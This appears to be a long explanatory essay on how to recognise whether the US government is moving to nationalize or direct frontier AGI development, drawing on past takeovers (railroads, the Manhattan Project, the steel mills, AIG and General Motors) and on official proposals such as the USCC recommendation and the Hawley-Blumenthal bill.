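# Signs That a Government Is Moving to Nationalize or Run AGI Development

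## What counts as nationalization, and what counts as a sign of it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the United States, private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build it. They are called frontier developers because they train the most capable AI models. The US government is mainly their customer and, increasingly, their regulator. Some researchers and executives expect it to go further and own, command or run the work itself.

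That prospect came into public view in early 2026, when the US Department of War (the Pentagon) and Anthropic fell out over the company's limits on military use of its models. According to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), the dispute exposed a question that had mostly been discussed by AI safety researchers, officials in classified settings and scenario writers: what would lead a government to decide that a frontier developer is too important to stay in private hands? Any answer depends on what "nationalization" means, and people use the word for different things.

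### Ownership and control

In the strict sense, nationalization is the transfer of a company or its assets from private to state ownership. Ownership means holding the shares and collecting the profits, which is different from controlling the company's decisions. For a frontier developer, the most important decisions are what to train, who holds the model weights, who has access to the finished model, whether and when to release it, and how to divide up computing power.

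Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to input. They are stored as computer files, so anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission and try to remove its safeguards. Custody of the weights is therefore close to custody of the model. Computing power means specialized chips and the data centers and electricity needed to run them. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips, and the developer needs more to serve its customers, so whoever allocates the chips has a lot of influence over which projects go ahead.

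A government can own part of an AI developer and have almost no control over it. Suppose the US Treasury buys 20% of Lakeside AI, an invented developer, takes no board seat and agrees to vote with the management. The Treasury collects a fifth of any dividend, but Lakeside still decides which model to build next, keeps the weights on its own servers, chooses its customers and releases products when it thinks they are ready.

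Suppose the government buys nothing, but Congress passes a law requiring Lakeside to get an agency's approval for every large training run and every release, store its weights in a government facility, serve only customers the agency has cleared, and hand over chips on demand. The shareholders keep all their shares and all the profit, but they no longer control the decisions that matter for AGI.

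Public debate often conflates government ownership with government control. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Days earlier Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, to fill a public fund. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks attacked the Sanders plan as "nationalization of AI". Lichtenberg also describes Trump as "nationalizing sections of the economy" because of government stakes in roughly 20 companies. The two proposals differ a good deal on control, because Sanders's fund would have voting rights and board seats, while Trump spoke only of a "partnership".

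International investment law has older terms for the difference between owning a property and controlling it, which UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, sets out in *Expropriation* (2012). A direct expropriation transfers title to a property or seizes the property outright, and lawyers usually reserve "nationalization" for takings across a whole industry or economy. An indirect expropriation leaves title with the owner, but the state interferes so heavily with the owner's rights that the investment loses all or most of its value, or the owner loses control of it. When this happens through a series of separate acts, it is called "creeping expropriation". Regulation can cost an owner just as much without counting as a taking, provided that it genuinely pursues a public purpose such as safety, does not discriminate, follows due process and is proportionate.

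These rules protect foreign investors and would not settle an American company's claim against its own government, but they establish that a state can take a company without changing who owns its shares. They fit AI imperfectly because they give so much weight to financial loss. A developer under tight state direction might lose no money if the government gave it generous contracts along with its orders.

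Sorting by who owns and who decides gives four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who owns the developer | Who makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Private shareholders | The company, within rules that the state enforces |
| Soft nationalization | Private shareholders | The company, but the state takes over a growing share |
| Government-run project | Private shareholders, the state or both | The state directs the training of frontier models |
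| Nationalization | The state | Usually the state, though it may leave managers a free hand |

Full state control, at the far end of the last column, means that the state decides what to train, who gets access and what to release, and the developer cannot refuse. The state can have this control without owning anything, as the Lakeside example shows.

A government-run project could take several forms. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that the US government might nationalize the existing developers, set up an independent project or partner with private companies. It might centralize all frontier work or back a single developer. They add that a partnership could begin with the modest aim of keeping a lead over other countries and become full nationalization once the government wants a decisive military advantage. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine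 Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier development. They think the US government will probably pursue such a project, and they consider it far too dangerous.

### Control lever by lever

In 2024, the researchers Cheng and Katzke used the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual increase in state control over companies that stay privately owned. They argued against expecting a new Manhattan Project, the wartime program in which the US government built the atomic bomb.

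Cheng and Katzke argue that the US government will want more say over AI developers as their models improve, because American companies lead the field, advanced AI bears on military power, and the government treats military and technological superiority as a top priority. They see much less reason for it to want to own the companies. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business. A seizure would bring lawsuits and political resistance, destroy shareholder value, and perhaps slow the research the government hoped to secure.

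So the government would use policy levers instead. Cheng and Katzke sort these into thirteen sets, most of which range from mild to severe. For training, the state might first require developers to report large runs, then require advance approval, then license development, and in an extreme case ban it. Controls on computing power range from compulsory reporting through permits and central allocation to state ownership of the largest chip clusters. The levers also include shareholding, from a minority stake to a full buyout. The government would combine levers to address its current concerns and use more severe measures as those concerns grew.

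Outright ownership would be a last resort. In one of their invented scenarios, set in 2035, the government buys out a single biotech startup whose AI has made bioweapons easy to design, but does not take over the AI industry. It moves the startup's staff into a national agency and bans research on the technique elsewhere in the country.

All of this is a forecast, and the list of obstacles is its weakest part. Cost and legal trouble would deter a government that saw AI as one important technology among several. But if officials came to believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would decide the country's future, they would probably find the money and a legal route. Cheng and Katzke answer that ownership would still add little, because the state mainly cares about keeping the technology from China and controlling certain uses, such as weapons and cyber operations,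 which it can do without running a consumer software business. They add that officials may take years to become so alarmed, and would use other policy tools in the meantime. Their argument is reasonable about the order of events but less convincing about the eventual outcome.

One objection to the label "soft nationalization" is that it is too broad. Most American industries are heavily regulated, and nobody says the state has nationalized them, even softly. If a duty to report training runs counts as soft nationalization, the term covers both routine inspections and near-takeovers. It may also turn people against oversight they would have accepted under a plainer name. Cheng and Katzke concede the point for many individual levers, especially monitoring and oversight.

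Other writers have since made the term harder to use by giving it different meanings. Cheng and Katzke mostly use "soft" nationalization to mean control, but the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies it to partial ownership through equity stakes and profit-sharing. R Street opposes every version and has a reason to group them, since it believes each stake gives officials another way to press a company over what its models may produce.

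The objection is right about single measures. A reporting rule is regulation, and so is a safety standard that applies equally to all developers. The term "soft nationalization" makes sense only for a trend in which one decision after another passes from the company to the state. A practical test is what happens when the developer disagrees. Under ordinary regulation, a company that meets the published conditions can go ahead even if an official dislikes its plans. As control shifts to the state, the outcome increasingly depends on an official's judgment about the particular company and model, and in the extreme case the company cannot refuse.

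Tribunals face a similar problem with creeping expropriation, but they have the advantage of ruling afterwards, when they can see the whole series of acts. Anyone watching a government partway through the process can see only the first few.

### What makes a useful signpost

Intelligence analysts use "signpost" to mean an observable event that helps show which of several possible futures is arriving. For AGI, a signpost is a publicly observable event that is more likely if the state is moving toward full control than if it is not. *Indicators* (2012), a Pherson Associates presentation for law-enforcement analysts, sets a stricter standard. It calls for a set of observable events that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the thing in question were happening. Hardly any single event in AI policy would meet that standard. Three tests help separate the better candidates from the worse.

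An event counts as a sign only if people outside the government can see it. This rules out a lot, because much of the contact between developers and security agencies is secret, and even public traces can disappear. The Cairo Review mentions that the Commerce Department posted a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined a voluntary testing program, then took the page down shortly afterward.

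An absence of signs is hard to interpret for the same reason. Before India's nuclear tests of 1998, US intelligence agencies had reported no indication of a test in the near term. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter for intelligence analysts, Richards Heuer argues that they should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see any evidence if India were hiding its preparations. The same question applies when there is no sign of a secret government AI project.

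The event also has to come early enough to be useful. A law transferring Anthropic's shares to the Treasury would be public and unambiguous, but by then the takeover would already have happened. Legislators who want to prevent a takeover, or write safeguards into one, need notice before the terms are settled.

A good signpost seldom appears when no takeover is under way, and most candidates fail this test. Heuer compares weak evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but is little help in identifying the illness. A large military contract for AI is weak evidence in the same way, because a government would sign one whether it meant to take over the supplier or only wanted to buy software.

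A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if a takeover is under way ÷ chance of the sign if not)

Suppose an observer puts the probability of a takeover at 5% (all figures here are invented). A sign that appears in 90% of takeovers, but also in 60% of other cases, raises the probability only to about 7%. A sign that appears in 30% of takeovers and 2% of other cases raises it to about 44%. The second sign would be absent from most takeovers, but it is much stronger evidence when it appears.

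Statements tend to be weak evidence by this test. Heuer works through a hypothetical assessment of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement has no value as evidence, because he might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten to attack and do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are better evidence, since Iraq would be more likely to make them if it were preparing to act.

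Early signs of nationalization can be ambiguous, because a government with modest aims would also ask developers for information or test their models. Unmistakable signs tend to come late. Heuer advises analysts to write down in advance what would change their minds, which makes it harder to explain away events that contradict their view.

A sign of nationalization need not reveal a plan, either. The Cairo Review suggests that soft nationalization in the United States may advance less through legislation than through improvised responses to crises. Officials could then end up with full control without ever having decided to take it. Their stated intentions would then be a poor guide, and it would be more useful to track which decisions developers can still make for themselves.

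## What came before past government takeovers of industries and technologies?

Past US government takeovers of private industries and new technologies show which decisions the government made first and how much warning the owners had. Four episodes cover most of the methods it has used: the railroads in World War I, atomic energy in World War II, the steel mills in 1952, and the rescues of the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors in the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

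### The railroads, 1916 to 1920

Railroads were the largest U.S. industry in 1917, and the government had been regulating them more tightly for a decade. Between 1906 and 1913, courts and lawmakers strengthened the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that approved railroad rates, according to Martorelli's *When the Government Took Over the Railroads* (2024). The commission tended to grant smaller rate increases than the companies requested, and only after long delays. Income fell 11% in the recession of 1914. By 1917 nearly one-fifth of the railroads were in bankruptcy, according to EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act*.

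Congress gave the president power to seize the railroads 16 months before he used it. In 1916 the railroad unions were threatening a general strike, which President Woodrow Wilson headed off that September with a law shortening the working day, according to the encyclopedia entry *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* notes that around the same time, Congress authorized the president to take over transport systems in wartime. It did so in a single paragraph of an army spending act of August 29, 1916, while the United States was still at peace.

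The partial measures began in April 1917, when the country entered the war. Within days, five railroad executives formed the Railroads' War Board to coordinate the lines voluntarily, partly hoping to keep the government out. At first, officials were willing to work through them. A *Memorandum Concerning Section 6. Interstate Commerce Commission*, held by the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library, recommended that the president name the executives' committee as an official board to decide which shipments moved first.

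Voluntary coordination worked for a few months. The shortage of freight cars had shrunk to 33,000 by July but passed 148,000 in November, while more than 180,000 loaded cars sat at East Coast ports, according to Martorelli's article in the magazine Financial History (2024). In late November the War Board ordered all railroads east of Chicago to pool their locomotives, cars and terminals. A week later the Interstate Commerce Commission advised Congress that voluntary action would never be enough. It proposed either suspending most antitrust law so that the railroads could operate as one organization or having the government take possession of them.

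In a proclamation of December 26, Wilson (1917) took possession and control of the nation's railroads from noon on December 28, giving the owners two days' notice. He explained in *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* that the war required the lines to run "under a single authority". He put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. Directors and managers kept running the trains in their companies' names, but McAdoo's orders overrode everyone else's, including the regulators'. Shareholders still owned the railroads throughout the period of government control.

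The terms of payment came after the takeover. Wilson's proclamation promised the companies a yearly sum equal to their average net operating income over the three years to June 1917, and the Federal Control Act (1918), passed in March, confirmed that figure as a ceiling. The government kept any income above it. The act also set up a $500 million fund for expenses and let owners who disputed the amount go to a panel of referees and then to court. The payments totaled just over $1 billion.

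Under the same act, the government had to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty. State control had worked reasonably well. Pooling had turned the car shortage into a mild surplus within a year. McAdoo asked for five more years, and the unions lobbied to make nationalization permanent. But according to Financial History, shippers, managers and the public were much less patient once the fighting stopped. Congress ended federal control on March 1, 1920, after 26 months. The *Transportation Act of 1920* preserved the president's power to take over the railroads in another war.

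### Atomic energy, 1939 to 1946

The law came last in the government's takeover of atomic energy. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history for the Department of Energy, dates the first official concern to October 1939, when an adviser brought President Franklin Roosevelt a letter in which Albert Einstein warned that a uranium chain reaction might make an extremely powerful bomb and that Germany was probably working on it. Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which met on October 21. Its first spending, in February 1940, was $6,000. University scientists did most of the research at this stage, and private foundations paid for most of it.

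State control then grew through a series of reorganizations. In June 1940 Roosevelt approved a National Defense Research Committee under Vannevar Bush, an engineer and science administrator. Bush removed the military members from the uranium committee, barred foreign-born scientists from joining it and blocked further publication on uranium. A year later he moved up to a new office that reported directly to the president. Two scientific reviews in the spring and summer of 1941 disappointed him because neither gave any assurance that a weapon would be ready in time for the war.

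The outlook changed in July 1941, when the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the British government, reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb small enough for existing aircraft, and that one could be ready in about two years. Bush briefed Roosevelt in October and got permission to explore construction with the Army. Roosevelt approved the effort in January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor. In June he gave the Army responsibility for building the plants, along with about 60% of the following year's budget, and in September General Leslie Groves took command of the project. From then on, scientists played a supporting role in a construction program that cost about $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

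Gosling concludes that "no single decision created" the Manhattan Project. By the time Roosevelt approved $500 million in December 1942, smaller decisions had already committed the country to it. Someone waiting for a dramatic announcement would have missed the takeover. The project was so secret that many of its own workers learned what they had been building from radio reports about Hiroshima.

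It did leave one public trace, which was that journals stopped publishing fission research. American and British physicists had tried to stop publishing on fission voluntarily in 1939, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused to join them, and papers kept appearing for about another year, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched the journals for work on fission, found nothing recent from Britain, America or Germany, and wrote to Stalin that these countries must be building a bomb, according to the Linda Hall Library. The same inference would be much weaker for AI, because frontier developers already withhold their methods to protect their business.

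Congress legislated on atomic energy only after the war. An early bill would have kept a strong military presence in atomic research and punished security violations with up to ten years in prison. Many of the project's scientists objected, and President Truman withdrew his support. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which he signed on August 1, made the field a state monopoly under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. All fissile material became the commission's property, and previous owners were to receive "just compensation." The commission also became the sole owner of production plants, except for research facilities too small to yield enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private contractors could still operate the government's plants.

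This monopoly continued long after the war. In August 1964, President Johnson signed a bill that allowed private companies to own reactor fuel for the first time (Johnson, 1964, *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*).

### The steel mills, 1952

The steel seizure was the quickest of the wartime takeovers, and it failed. In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. President Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that reviewed wartime pay. In March 1952 the board recommended a raise, which the companies would not accept without a large price increase. On April 8, hours before a strike was due, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's mills. Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to keep managing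 the mills for the government.

Truman could have sought a court order under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to keep the workers on the job for eighty days. But Congress had passed that law over his veto, and many people considered it hostile to unions, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also included a power to requisition property, which has since lapsed, but his lawyers thought using it would be too slow. He relied instead on the general powers of his office.

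The companies sued, and a district judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended that order. On June 2, 1952, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power for labor disputes when it wrote the Taft–Hartley Act. Black also rejected the government's argument that the president could act as commander in chief, because command of the armed forces did not extend to taking private property at home to stop a strike. He wrote that such a seizure amounted to making law, which is Congress's job. The three dissenters thought Truman had acted properly to protect defense programs that Congress had approved, while leaving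 Congress free to overrule him.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately, and lawyers now cite his opinion more than Black's. He had been Roosevelt's attorney general, and Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, began by admitting that vague presidential powers have "practical advantages and grave dangers". He proposed to judge a president's act by where Congress stands:

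- When Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest. A court will strike the act down only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
- When the act goes against what Congress has expressed or implied, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". He can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject.

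Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had already set procedures for taking property and Truman had followed none of them. Under his test, if Congress debated a power to seize AI developers and voted it down, a president who seized one anyway would be in roughly the same legal position as Truman. The president would have a better chance if Congress had said nothing.

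The government returned the mills at once, having held them for eight weeks, and a 53-day strike followed. No court had to decide what the government owed the owners.

### AIG and General Motors, 2008 to 2013

The government took over both companies because they had run out of money. AIG had sold huge amounts of insurance against losses on mortgage-backed securities and could not meet the resulting demands for cash. Its chief executive raised the possibility of emergency help with the New York Federal Reserve in late July 2008. On September 16, a day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. In return, the government took a 79.9% stake and replaced the chief executive. The government had taken no partial measures first. The legal basis was a 1932 clause of the Federal Reserve Act that allows emergency lending in "unusual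 and exigent circumstances".

Support for AIG eventually reached about $182 billion in commitments, and the government's stake rose to about 92% in January 2011. The Treasury then sold its shares in stages and had sold them all by December 2012. The government as a whole made nearly $23 billion in profit. A company controlled by AIG's former chief executive sued over the way the government had obtained its shares. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand equity in exchange for a loan, but awarded no damages because the shareholders would have done no better if AIG had gone bankrupt. An appeals court threw out the finding two years later because the company had no standing to bring the claim.

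General Motors came under state control more gradually. In December 2008 the Senate blocked a rescue bill for the carmakers. President Bush then lent General Motors $13.4 billion from a fund that Congress had created in October to rescue the financial system. In March 2009 the Obama administration rejected the company's recovery plan and made its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign. The government did not yet own a significant stake, but it could force him out because the company would have collapsed without further loans. General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June, and its shareholders got essentially nothing. A new company emerged on July 10, with the Treasury holding 60.8% of its shares.

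Once it was the majority owner, the administration said it would stay out of daily management and vote only on major corporate matters. It sold much of its stake when the company returned to the stock market in November 2010, and the rest by December 2013. The Treasury recovered about $39 billion of the roughly $50 billion it had put in.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Trigger | First partial measure to takeover | Did a statute come first? | Did the state keep control? |
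|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Wartime freight congestion | 8 months | Yes, 16 months earlier | No, it returned them after 26 months |
| Atomic energy | Fear of a German bomb | 28 months, to the Army's entry in June 1942 | No, Congress legislated four years later | Yes, with a full monopoly on fissile material until 1964 |
| Steel mills | Threatened strike during a war | Under 4 months | No | No, it lost in court after 8 weeks |
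| AIG | Imminent default | None: the takeover came first | Yes, a general lending power from 1932 | No, it sold its last shares after 4 years |
| General Motors | Imminent bankruptcy | 7 months | Yes, a financial rescue fund set up that autumn | No, it sold its last shares after 4 years |

The third column depends on what counts as a partial measure. The railroads had more than a decade of warning if rate regulation counts, but less than eight months if only government orders do, because the industry itself created the War Board. On any reasonable reading, though, the last stage was short wherever the government could take over a working industry. It took more than two years only for atomic energy, where the government had to build the industry first.

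When the government took over property that already had private owners, having a statute to rely on mattered a great deal. Wilson had one and kept the railroads for as long as Congress allowed, but Truman lost the steel mills because he had no statute he was willing to use. The AIG and General Motors rescues relied on general statutes that Congress had not written with an insurer or a carmaker in mind. A future takeover of an AI developer might therefore rest on a law that does not mention AI, which a search for AI bills alone would miss.

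The managers usually stayed, too. Railroad officers and steel executives kept running their companies under government orders, and the atomic plants relied on contractors such as the chemical company DuPont. Even at AIG and General Motors, the government replaced the top leaders but left the rest of the organization in place. Seeing the same managers at an AI developer would therefore be poor evidence that it was still independent.

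### How far the Manhattan Project analogy holds

The atomic bomb had no commercial market or established industry in 1942. This is an obvious weakness in the comparison to the Manhattan Project that people who expect a state AGI program usually make. The government was the bomb's only customer, and no company lost a business when the Army took over. Groves instead had to persuade reluctant DuPont managers to take part by appealing to their patriotism.

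Frontier AI has paying customers around the world, and some of the most valuable companies in history are building it. A government that took over a developer would have to decide whether to keep serving those customers, and compensating the owners would be very expensive. Hardly anyone knew about Groves's decisions, so he could make them with little regard for ordinary politics. An AI takeover would be harder to keep secret, because millions of people would notice if a popular AI service changed hands or disappeared.

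Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, reply that despite these differences, massive funding and strategic urgency would make an AGI program essentially like the Manhattan Project. Instead of building a remote laboratory, the state could secretly support private companies, with the work spread over many sites. They note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4% of US GDP at their peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy.

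Levin and Maas also explain why such a program might start suddenly. Some scientific problems depend on a few people having the right ideas in the right order, and extra money does little to speed them up. Others break down into well-defined parts that many teams can work on at once. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend it on, whereas by 1942 scientists did. A government might therefore ignore AGI for years, then change course within months once its advisers became convinced that more money could solve the remaining problems.

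The MAUD report did more to persuade Washington to pursue the atomic bomb than two years of warnings from physicists, because it offered a specific design and date. The closest equivalent for AGI would be an official assessment that it was achievable by a stated date and at a stated cost. That assessment would probably be secret, as the MAUD report was.

The argument about spending is out of date. Levin and Maas assumed that private companies could not fund a program on this scale, and they took the absence of any AI lab with even a multibillion-dollar annual budget as a sign that nobody thought AGI was close. In 2025, 0.4% of US GDP was about $120 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly three times that on capital projects that year, much of it for AI. A large federal AI budget would therefore no longer stand out, and a government in a hurry would have little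 reason to start from nothing. Levin and Maas loosely define a Manhattan-scale effort as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. If a leading developer spends, say, $30 billion a year, even the low end of that range would cost $300 billion a year, or 1% of GDP.

Combining what the AI companies already have would be cheaper, so the railroads are a better guide than the Manhattan Project to how a takeover of AI might work. In 1917 the United States had enough locomotives and freight cars, but they belonged to competing companies, and the government mainly made the owners pool them. The AI equivalent would be an order for rival developers to pool chips, model weights or research staff. The Manhattan Project still helps explain why a government might act and how little the public might see.

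### What four cases cannot show

All of these episodes ended in a takeover, however brief. They can suggest how often a given sign appears before a takeover, but not how often it appears when none follows. When officials consider a seizure and decide against it, they leave fewer records, usually a memo but no proclamation or court case.

Laws that permit takeovers are often in place before one happens, but they are also in place almost all the rest of the time, so they can be a misleading sign. The government had a wartime seizure power before Wilson took over the railroads in 1917. It kept that power after 1920, yet during World War II it held the railroads only for about three weeks, in the winter of 1943–44, to prevent a strike. The lending power behind the AIG rescue had existed for 76 years by the time of the rescue.

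Heavy government spending also doesn't always lead to a takeover. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which Levin and Maas describe as an abortive attempt at what people would now call AGI. The government did not take over the computer industry as a result.

The selection also leaves out industries that the state controlled for decades without seizing them. The R Street Institute points to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided what routes American airlines could fly and what fares they could charge. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to run the board in the 1970s, concluded that it served the airlines' interests so thoroughly that the government should abolish it, and he helped to do so. The board had this control for forty years, but the airlines have no takeover date to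 list.

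## Who is calling for a government AGI project, and how official are the calls?

Calls for a government AGI project are easy to track because they are public from the start, unlike most of the decisions behind the Manhattan Project. But many are weak evidence that a government will act, because people often call for things that governments never do. A call is stronger evidence if the caller risked or gave up something to make it, and if the caller has some power to act on it.

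The more official a call for a government AGI project is, the stronger the evidence that one is coming. Commentators can easily call for nationalization whether or not it is likely, and they have no means of carrying it out. Company leaders know the technology and talk to officials, but they may stand to gain from what they propose. Members of an official advisory body have to agree on a recommendation, and Congress has at least asked for their opinion. A bill's sponsors can vote for it and have had to turn the idea into legal duties, though most bills never become law. An enacted law normally needs majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. An appropriation also commits money that could have gone to other programs, and Congress would hardly ever fund a government AGI project unless it meant to have one.

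### Commentators and company leaders

The best-known forecast is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also treats him as a supporter of the idea, and in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) cites him for the vision of an American "Manhattan project for AI" that competes with a similar project in China. As of December 2026, it is too early to score the prediction. It was one person's reasoning about how officials would react to better AI, so it is not evidence that any official had such a plan.

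The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He first made the case in late October 2026 in the outlet Zeteo, where many readers took it for a bailout because France had paid owners heavily for the industries it nationalized in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He calls this a question of sovereignty, arguing that a handful of rich men control a weapon of mass destruction that will also destroy white-collar jobs, and that the public has no way to check what they are building.

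Ackerman names the Defense Production Act as the law the government would use. But that law no longer contains the requisition power that Truman's lawyers considered in 1952, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Ackerman admits that none of the books that inspired him proposed nationalization. He says he wants the American left to get comfortable talking about it, which suggests that no campaign exists yet and he is trying to start one.

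Leaders of the frontier developers have mostly asked for things other than a government AGI project. In September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined the pledge and paused training of its most capable models. At the end of the month, top AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. All of these steps were voluntary. A developer that asked the state to take over its decisions about training or release would be giving up its most valuable power, so such a request would be much stronger evidence than a request for contracts or subsidies.

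### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The most official call for a government AGI program came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024 its twelve members voted unanimously for a report with 32 recommendations. The first one in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission asked Congress to do two things in particular:

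- Give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding to match, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies and others.
- Direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the top priority in the system that decides which orders suppliers must fill first.

Both requests concern government purchasing, whereas in the original Manhattan Project the government owned the plants and the Army ran the program. The Commission did not ask Congress to buy the developers, take custody of model weights or decide which models to release. The government might have come to direct the training, but that would have depended on contracts nobody had written. The recommendation also did not specify a sum.

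The Commission's goal was more ambitious than its means. It defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what other writers call superintelligence.

Winning a unanimous vote from members of both parties is harder than publishing a magazine column, but the Commission can only advise. Of its six public hearings that year, one covered emerging technologies and none was specifically about AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military. He argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

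The commissioners kept pressing for the plan for a while. Axios (2025) interviewed Randall Schriver, then vice chair, and Michael Kuiken about it in February 2025. But nine of the ten key recommendations in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025) are public, and none of them is for an AGI program. On AI, the Commission wanted Chinese customers to have access to the most advanced exportable chips only through a rented cloud service. It still proposed a big national goal, "Quantum First" by 2030, but this was for quantum computing.

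The tenth key recommendation is classified, and the public text says only that it concerns competition with China in advanced technology. It could be a revised AGI program or something unrelated, so readers cannot tell from the public list whether the Commission dropped the idea.

The 2026 report came out on November 18. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, describes proposals for security reviews of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would also have to certify that their sales do not take manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary does not mention an AGI program. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out with Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair, the same two men who had promoted the project to Axios, so new leadership does not explain the change. They may have concluded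 that Congress was not interested, or that the companies were already spending so much that public money would add little.

### The bill that mentions nationalization

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would create a program at the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems. The program would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence.

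The department would prepare these options only if superintelligence "seems likely to arise", and the bill would not authorize it to carry any of them out. That condition might be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Apart from the self-modification, this is close to ordinary definitions of AGI.

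The bill's other provisions would have more immediate effect:

- They cover systems whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.
- Developers would have to join the program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request.
- Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.
- Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might include licensing, and it would update the plan every year.
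- The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The duty to hand over weights matters more than the word "nationalization", because it would let the government obtain a working copy of every covered model. It would not give the department a veto, so a developer that took part and supplied what the department asked for could release its model even if the tests went badly. Later bills on model approval go further on that point.

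*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) is a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher also work. It welcomes the bill and its readiness to put nationalization "on the table". Its main criticism is that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it inside the company, where a superintelligence could already be dangerous.

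The Senate sent S. 2938 to its commerce committee the day it was introduced. The bill has not become law, and it appropriates no money. AI bills have not become much easier to pass since then. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Lau and colleagues describe the effort to pass binding safeguards as stalled.

### Different motives, different kinds of control

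People who want the state to take charge of AGI disagree about what it should do next.

| Motive | Typical supporters | What the state would most need to control | What it could leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | The Commission, Aschenbrenner | Chip supply, security of the weights, pace of training | Share ownership and most consumer products |
| Safety | Supporters of S. 2938 | Whether developers may train or release a model | Profits and share ownership |
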